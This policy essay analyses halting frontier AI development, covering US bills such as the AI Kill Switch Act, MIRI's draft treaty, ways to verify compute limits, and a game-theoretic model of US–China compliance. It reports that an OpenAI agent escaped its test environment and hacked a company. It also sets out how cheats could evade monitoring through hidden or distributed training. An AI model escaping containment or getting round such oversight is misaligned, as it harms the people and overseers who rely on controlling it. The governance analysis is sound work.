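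In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In July, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a technology company, two other members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported that the act would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier companies to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop expressed doubt that the solution was as simple as a switch. Still, the bill is aimed at systems that are already running, and the agent that prompted it came from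 a model still in testing, so this power might reach research inside a company, which a block on release would not affect.

Three stronger bills were circulating by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from three other House members and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill, which goes furthest, would require approval before any advanced model is released. If it passed, the informal licensing that Conner describes would have a basis in statute.

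Congress has not passed any of them. Rivals now match a new capability within about four to eight months, and the Senate talks alone show that Congress can easily take that long. A power to order a halt would probably have to be in law before a breakthrough made it necessary.

### The case against giving government this power

Any official who can block a model can also bargain over it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, first for good purposes and later to control what models may tell people. It points to China, where the government decides which AI products citizens can use. Conner, on the other side of politics, similarly worries that under secret rules the White House could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the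 Democrats. Such fears are hard to dismiss because the Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court when the Commerce letter arrived.

Supporters of legislation reply that the informal system is more open to abuse than a statutory one would be. Conner wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Amodei would allow blocking only for his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. This is a strong answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but some danger remains because a president would also find clear legal authority easier to use.

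The constitutional objection to a halt is that it may restrict speech. US courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before publication, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Model weights differ from source code because no person writes or reads them as text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out some of these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, where it required quick decisions, prompt review by a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. Rules on open-weight models face the greatest legal risk, because releasing the weights means publishing them. Thorlin (2026),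 in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate these models. A limit on training compute might be easier to defend, because it restricts the use of machines and leaves people free to publish what they know.

State laws have become a bargaining chip in Congress. Morrison Foerster (2025) explained that Trump signed an order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI and to seek a federal law that would override it. The first House draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and Senate negotiators also planned to override some of them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the House draft offered too little in return. Supporters of overriding state laws usually argue that fifty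 sets of rules would be costly and that national security is a federal matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate in September for binding federal standards that states could exceed. These groups seem to be winning, since none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. For a halt, the existing state laws matter mainly as a source of information, because none of them can stop a model. Overriding them would do more harm if Congress then failed to give a federal regulator the same reports.

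Smaller companies have reason to suspect rules that the market leader proposes. Testing and legal advice cost roughly the same whatever a company's revenue, and a delayed launch hurts a firm with one product more than it hurts Google. Applying the rules only above a compute threshold would address much of this concern, because any company that can afford such a large training run can probably afford the tests. A threshold does not help developers of open-weight models. If the law requires companies to be able to reverse a release, only those that keep their weights private, such as Anthropic, can comply. Congress could instead require stricter testing of open-weight models before publication, which would still burden their developers but would account for the fact that nobody can recall the models afterward.

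## Could anyone check that a halt was being kept?

A government that orders a halt still has to find out whether anyone is breaking it. At home it can demand records and search buildings, but rival states have no such rights over each other, and neither is likely to stop for long on the other's word. They would need verification, meaning ways to check each other's compliance. For a ban on large training runs, inspectors would have to count AI chips as they leave the factory, find the data centres that hold them, check what the chips are computing, and search for any that have been hidden.

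### What the draft treaty would require

How hard a halt is to check depends on its rules. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a useful test case because it gives a number for almost everything. It caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

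Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and faster AI chips. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

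A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. If either suspected a secret data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council calling for one. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher points out that no state has ever used the procedure.

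In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They repeated this judgement in the version published in July 2026. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) was more specific, saying that small data centres would be hard to find, that the ban on research would be hard to verify, and that the treaty might come too late, after AI systems had taken over most of the research.

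The draft also leaves the chips in place, so a country that expelled the inspectors could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might extend the time needed to resume to a decade or more. They decided against it because the world would also lose the use of existing AI.

### Counting chips from the factory

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing such a treaty into three problems: bringing all new chips under monitoring, keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, and finding chips that are already hidden. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They compared eight proposals, including the one by Scher and colleagues. Seven would send inspectors into data centres, but two contain no measures for finding hidden ones.

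New chips are the easiest to control, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher guessed in his talk that about three factories produce all the processors for AI chips. Inspectors there could record each chip and follow it through packaging to its data centre. Under the draft treaty, any factory that could not join this system would have to stop making AI chips.

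Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Sales records cover most of them, but no international register exists. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those would fill a 10,000-chip data centre. The untraced chips probably include smuggled ones and those made by China's own growing industry.

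Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times would show roughly how far away it was. It would sign its replies with a secret key, so an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats location reports as a technology for later. Developing well-secured chips would take two to five years, according to an estimate in the draft treaty, and manufacturers would then need time to produce them or retrofit old ones. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave.

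### How many chips would a cheat need?

Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that the treaty uses as its standard. A run of C operations on n chips then takes

C / (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

For 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, this comes to 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep unregistered, would need about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and more efficient use of the hardware. Even at two years, a single unregistered cluster would be an unattractive way to cheat.

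Better algorithms shorten these times. The last two columns of the table show how long it would take to reproduce a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today if the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of the published estimates.

| H100s | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 20 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 3 months | 1 month |
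| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | 8 hours |

If the compute required fell tenfold a year, 16 chips would need only 18 days after two years. To keep the five-year delay even at the slower rate, the treaty's officials would have to cut the limit for unregistered clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and two the year after. Scher and colleagues warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

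### Finding data centres

Large data centres are easy to spot. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

| Method | 10,000 H100s (10 megawatts) | 1,000 H100s (1 megawatt) | 100 H100s (100 kilowatts) | What it needs |
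|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Mostly reliable | Cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No permission |
| Aircraft and drones | Mostly reliable | Sharper pictures of the same ordinary equipment | Nothing distinctive to see | Access to airspace |
| Electricity records | Visible, but similar to a factory or cryptocurrency mine | Similar to a supermarket or cold store | One of millions of similar customers | Help from the power company |
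| Documents and informants | Many staff, permits and sales records | Fewer traces | Very few traces | Varies |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that these methods work fairly well down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide, and much less well below that. The figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

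Their plain-language summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That depends heavily on the treaty's compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP, which a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass in three days. In less than ten months, the same cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. Satellites therefore cannot enforce that limit.

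They could help much more in checking a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the eight proposals use, because the same 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach it. But 10²⁷ is roughly fifteen times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, so a halt at that level would not stop much for now. Checking a ceiling low enough to hold capabilities at today's level has to rely on chip records, domestic police work and informants. Such a ceiling also needs limits on research to keep it from becoming obsolete.

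### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, which is mostly inference on existing models. The most direct method is for the data centre's owner to log every job and for inspectors to rerun a sample to see whether the results match. Inspectors then add up the computing time that is unaccounted for and check whether a forbidden run could fit into it. The margin for error is small, because in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, one per cent of the computing time equals the full-time work of 1,000 chips, which is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

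Running jobs again has two practical problems. Both sides have to trust the computers that do it, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve when the data may include military or commercial secrets. The same calculation can also give slightly different answers on different machines, so inspectors might have to accept approximate matches, which a cheat could exploit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research, Naci Cankaya showed that most of this variation comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. An inspector who knows the arrangement can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on a different type of machine.

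Inspectors could also measure the chips from outside. Training and inference tend to use memory and power differently, and researchers have built software that detects training from these differences. A determined cheat would try to disguise the training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, but are far more informative when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

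Another option is to make training impractical on chips that are supposed to do only inference. In an ordinary training run, groups of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions mainly sends text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but limit the speed of the group's connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. However, newer training methods exchange updates much less often, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats them as a threat to the assumption that training needs fast connections between groups.

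Cankaya and four colleagues propose a device on every cable entering or leaving a data centre. It would send inspectors a digital fingerprint of all the traffic. The inspectors could not read the data, but they could later demand that the owner send the same data again and check that the fingerprints match. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could do something similar by recording what is in the chip's memory. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

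Scher and Thiergart also wrote that the vast majority of the methods they examined would need years of research before they could be used. Researchers produced working demonstrations of some parts in 2026, but inspectors do not yet have a complete system that could withstand a hostile government. If states agreed to a halt soon, they would have to rely on people on site. Where that was not enough, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off, which inspectors could confirm fairly easily. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem solvable mainly because shutdown is always available as a last resort. But widespread shutdowns would deprive people of the existing AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

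### Finding the chips nobody declared

None of these checks helps with a data centre that is missing from the register. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding them. Both are already used in other fields. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for informants and their families.

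How well this would work against a government is uncertain. A secret data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. But the Soviet Union kept the details of its vast biological weapons programme secret for more than a decade, and an AI project kept secret for that long would probably finish before anyone exposed it. However, AI researchers, at least in the United States, can travel and change jobs more freely than Soviet scientists could.

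A cheat might also avoid large buildings by spreading one training run over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then shares its changes with the others over the internet. If this worked perfectly, 63 sites with 16 chips each would match a single cluster of 1,000 chips and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, yet none would have to register as a separate cluster. The draft treaty forbids linking small clusters like this, but inspectors would have to find the sites and prove that they were working together.

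In practice, splitting training across sites makes it less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated such runs, assuming ordinary internet connections and a two-year limit. It found that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold it considered without registering a cluster. Rahman works at MIRI, so the results were inconvenient for his own institute's treaty. The hardware would cost a few million dollars at most for 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly $4 billion for 10²⁶. The larger run would also waste much of its compute, producing a model no better than a well-planned run at a single site could produce with about a fifth as much. These results extrapolate from much smaller experiments, and better methods could make dispersed training cheaper.

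MIRI responded by tightening the draft. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit, so that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used by AI chips would also have to register. The paper estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of illicitly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. It argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that some of them would surely talk. This is convincing for the largest runs, but much less so for a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP, which in Rahman's simulation needs only a few sites and therefore few people who know about them.

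Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites. Lowering the limit would subject more ordinary owners to inspection, and a competent cheat might get around the internet providers' checks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes a developer that uses several clusters from a community project in which volunteers contribute their machines. A community project might be easier to find, because it has to recruit volunteers, but no single operator could shut it down.

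Some sceptics think this defeats the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view of a critic named Mueller that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over the world's computers. Mueller may prove right if training moves to consumer hardware. For now, dispersed training still needs specialised chips. It lets developers combine the chips they have but does not add any, as RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* observes. A good count of chips would therefore catch many cheats that a search for buildings would miss. Scher and Thiergart recommended in 2024 that governments concentrate on chips for this reason.

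### When the breakthrough is an idea

Chip inspections work best when a dangerous capability requires a large training run. If the breakthrough is a new method, the first evidence may be a few pages of notes and a small experiment. Many of the past innovations studied in the analysis Scher cites took less than about 10²¹ FLOP to develop. One H100 could do that much computation in a month, and the draft treaty requires developers to report a run only when it reaches ten times that amount.

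A single idea can also greatly reduce the compute needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2. An equally good idea would cut the time 16 chips need from five years to about eight months, and inspectors might get no warning.

Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. Some would apply to companies and universities that openly employ AI researchers. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. AI systems could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations, which would limit how much the human inspectors learned. Several employees could regularly certify that no forbidden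 work was going on. Such certification is cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.

Finding secret projects would require interviews, searches, informants and sting operations. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Together, these are partial measures more than a system. In his 2025 talk, Scher described the plan for verifying a research ban as throwing many methods at the problem and hoping that it works.

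Checking a halt is somewhat easier because some of the most important methods show their full benefit only at scale. A secret group would want to test its idea on a big cluster, and inspectors would be most likely to know about the big clusters. If every large run had to use approved techniques, reviewers could notice an unfamiliar one in the code. The group could still have the idea and use it on hidden chips, but the idea would be much harder to exploit.

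A ban would also discourage people who might never face an inspection, because most researchers want a legal job and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A drop that large seems plausible for companies and universities. However, a government that chose to cheat could protect its own researchers from the law, and a few hundred of the best might be enough to continue the work.

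### When AI does the research

Most of these methods assume that people do the research. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, and inspectors can watch for either. If a model could do the experts' work, the project would need only chips, leaving fewer people who could be interviewed or become informants. The model could also run day and night in an undeclared building. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect.

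Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training. They could run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on everything that users type and models produce, to flag anything that looks like AI research. AI companies already use classifiers to catch other forbidden uses. But users can disguise a request, and because a model needs few chips to run, inspectors would have to confirm that the classifier is running on nearly every cluster in the world. A reader of *Is a pause enforceable?* objected that once a treaty permits inference, activity in a data centre is no longer suspicious in itself.

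The alternative is to let chips run only approved models. That requires confidence that the approved models cannot do the forbidden research, and nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. It also requires a way to prove which model a chip is running. The nearest existing technology is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record.

How much of this is feasible depends on who has the model. If only its developer does, inspectors can concentrate on one company. Once the weights are public, the draft treaty would let anyone with up to 16 H100s run a small research project without inspection, and a rule against training would not stop them.

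### Privacy, trade secrets and scientific freedom

Counting chips intrudes on few people. The owners would lose some commercial secrecy, but governments already inspect nuclear plants and slaughterhouses far more closely. Companies would find it harder to accept checks on what the chips are doing. Under the draft treaty, inspectors from both the United States and China would examine the code and data for every run in the monitored range. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the resulting models, and it would have to share the information it receives with both governments. American and Chinese companies might therefore be showing their methods to the government of their strongest foreign competitors. Because these runs would stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would not see the companies' largest models, but the code could still reveal valuable techniques.

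Encrypted records and automated reviews could reduce this exposure, if both sides trusted the machines that produced them. The draft treaty would allow less physical access to military and intelligence facilities. That may be necessary to get any agreement, but a government that wanted to hide a forbidden run would probably do it there.

Monitoring inference is the most serious drawback for ordinary users. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their politics, and a program that searched all these conversations for AI research could easily search for something else. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A system that sent only suspected violations to human reviewers would be less intrusive, but users would still have to trust whoever decided what counted as a violation.

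Researchers would give up the most. The draft treaty provides for interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics and tracking where they work. Scher's list adds monitoring software on their work devices and secure offices where phones are not allowed. The treaty would also forbid its members to help banned research by funding, teaching or publishing it. The US Atomic Energy Act offers a precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone creates it, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. The comparison is also limited because few people outside weapons laboratories need to know how to build a bomb, while a more efficient way to train a general-purpose model could also help a hospital or a small company that cannot afford much computing.

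Tracking chips would be worth doing even for a government that has not decided whether it wants a halt, because it is fairly unobtrusive and takes time to set up. The case for policing research is much weaker, because it would restrict tens of thousands of people, most of whom have no wish to cheat, and might still miss a small state project. But without it, a ceiling on training compute would lose its value within a few years. Supporters of a long halt therefore have to defend limits on research as well, while a pause of a few months could probably work without them.

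## Would the United States and China comply?

Inspectors can detect cheating, but whether a country wants to cheat depends on what it expects to gain and how it expects its rival to respond. Economists study such decisions as games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the other does. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyses a pause as a game between a leader and a follower in AI, roles that currently fit the United States and China.

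### The race in numbers

In Gan's example, each country either pauses or advances. Each values its own survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. They share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. If both pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping 3, which is 1 for survival and 2 for half of the control, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

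The first number in each pair is the American result.

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States does better by advancing whether China pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). China faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why two governments that would each prefer a mutual halt might still race.

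Gan states that there is no evidence on which to base the values for survival and control, and the other inputs are also illustrative. How each government ranks the outcomes matters more than the numbers assigned to them, and that ranking depends on how dangerous the government thinks AI is. Putting different risk levels into Gan's formulas produces quite different games.

| Chance of catastrophe if neither, one or both advance | Both pause | Advance alone | Both advance | Pause alone | Best choice |
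|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Advance, whatever the rival does |
| 10, 20, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Advance, whatever the rival does |
| 10, 40, 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Do what the rival does |
| 10, 60, 80% | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If both governments put the risk of advancing alone at 40 per cent, neither wants to cheat on a pause, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Inspections would then mainly reassure each government that the other was complying. At 60 per cent, a government would pause even if its rival did not.

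However, both countries have to share this fear. If only the United States held the most pessimistic view in the table, it would pause whatever China did, and a less worried China would do best by advancing.

### Detection and a believable response

The risk of detection can deter cheating even when both governments are tempted. Suppose the United States will resume development if it discovers a Chinese breakout in time. China's payoff is then 1.0 if it cheats and is caught in time, 3.2 if it cheats and is not, and 2.5 if it complies. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent. If neither government believed there was any risk of catastrophe, the required chance would be 70 per cent.

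The threat to resume deters China only if China believes the United States would carry it out. In Gan's example it would, because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting while China advances gives it 0.6. But the threat is less believable if a race between the two looks much more dangerous than one country advancing alone. When Gan used risk figures from a scenario in which racing ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the United States preferred to keep waiting, and no amount of monitoring deterred China. The threat became believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause had made a race less deadly. A government that describes an AI race as suicidal may therefore struggle to convince others that it would resume one.

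### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The time available to respond depends on how quickly the follower could catch up. In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower must therefore close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

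In the simplest version, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches a halted leader after

ln(1 + u) / δ months.

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had kept pace with the leader until then, it takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times the original lead to catch up. This multiple is always above 1. It is 2 when diffusion supplies about four times as much progress as the follower's own research, so a six-month lead would last a year.

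Gan inferred the share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion rather than measuring it. Starting from a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, Gan calculated that diffusion must supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. In the constant-speed version of the model, a four-month lead would imply 94 per cent and an eight-month lead 58 per cent. The model gives a good reason to expect followers to slow down when a leader stops, but the year they would take to catch up is an assumption.

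A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's baseline, the leader can do this by using about 0.9 per cent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the gap still narrows, which leaves less time to react later.

In the same scenario, if the leader pauses alone for twelve months and keeps doing safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls almost as much as it would in a mutual pause of that length. The main benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, since a leader that paused alone for more than twelve months would be overtaken.

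### The agreement clock

During the pause in Gan's model, both countries stop capability research but keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme's potential speed doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same while both comply, but the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to close the gap. It needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheats from the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

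A shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times per month it would detect a secret programme. If the other country has w months to respond, the chance of detecting the programme in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating becomes unattractive when this chance reaches 32 per cent, which requires m to be at least 0.383 / w.

Each country must also gain at least as much from the agreement as it loses to monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Cooperation requires that this much monitoring be enough to deter a breakout. With these numbers, it is enough as long as the response time is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls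 to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

At month 18, cooperation is still worth 1.04 to each country after monitoring costs, slightly more than the 1.0 each would get from racing. By month 24 it is worth only 0.70, so both governments would rather race than pay for monitoring, even though enough of it could still deter a breakout.

Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not assured, because two governments that expect each other to race will both race. Deterrence is modest. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would miss a breakout 68 per cent of the time, and the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would still miss it about half the time. That may be enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it offers little protection against one that is overconfident or desperate.

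### What would move month 18.9

The result assumes a planned pause of 36 months, equal stakes for both countries, findings that are always true and public, and a government that can restart as soon as it learns of a breach. It also assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Changing a single assumption can change the date substantially.

| Change from Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
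|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The time to respond to a leader's breakout also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
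| The leader would need 36 months, not 18, to finish developing AI that surpasses human scientists | 19.1 |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, so the two countries gain more from cooperating and are less tempted to leave. Unequal stakes make compliance less likely because the weaker side has less to lose from a race.

Gan's follower is also surprisingly weak on its own, with research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. Bogaart and colleagues' figures for chips since 2022 imply that China has about 14 per cent as much computing power as the United States, which corresponds to 37 per cent of the American research speed under Gan's square-root rule. Gan's results for followers at 27 and 42 per cent are month 8.0 and month 2.5, so an agreement would have only a few months if China were that strong. This comparison is rough, because we can infer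 little from national totals about how many chips one secret project could use.

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Ben Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States has more time than the comparison of chips suggests.

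The model also depends on Gan's assumption that a country has lost its strategic position once the follower passes its frozen models. Yet in the main example, a leader that waits out the whole pause still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field before the follower does. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. A temporary lead could still matter, for instance if it gave one country much better tools for cyberattacks.

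Month 18.9 is therefore useless as a forecast, and Gan does not offer it as one. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is much more reliable, because it holds whenever computing power grows during the pause. A treaty could allow for this by requiring faster detection each year. Limiting the production of new chips would address the cause, but the chip industry would resist, and a pause that stops chip sales would be far more expensive than one that stops only training.

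Gan's model accounts for the money and effort that monitoring takes but not for the secrets that inspectors might learn. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Gan cites, think such exposure is a major reason why arms control is rare. The model also leaves out the harm from false alarms, which could be serious because a government that restarted development in response to one would end the agreement.

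### Sanctions and trade

Resuming development is the simplest response to a breach, but it ends the halt. Governments that want to preserve the halt need a way to make the offender stop.

In an article on countries that refuse to join its proposed treaty, MIRI expects to rely on economic pressure first and cites the sanctions on North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. But the sanctions did not stop North Korea from getting those weapons, and China could withstand far more pressure than North Korea. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when it answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need. The two governments then agreed to a truce. The current truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

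In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. To get an agreement at all, they say, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. In Gan's terms, the threat would lower what China could expect from a race and so increase its gain from cooperating. This would address the weaker side's reluctance more directly than better inspections would.

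The proposal needs leverage that the United States has not already used. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while building their own supply (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips and on foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. These restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to comply with a halt if they will stay in place either way. A threat to cut off chips works best with a credible offer to restore them.

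Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the United States as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of its technology controls, and says a middle path is more likely. Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that the controls will change with U.S. politics, which would weaken both U.S. threats to tighten them and offers to relax them.

A trade cut-off is also slow. It stops future deliveries but leaves China with the chips it already has, and in Gan's example a breakout takes 12 months at most. Cutting off chips could therefore help bring China into an agreement or prevent a long secret programme, but it could not stop a breakout already well under way.

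### Sabotage and attack

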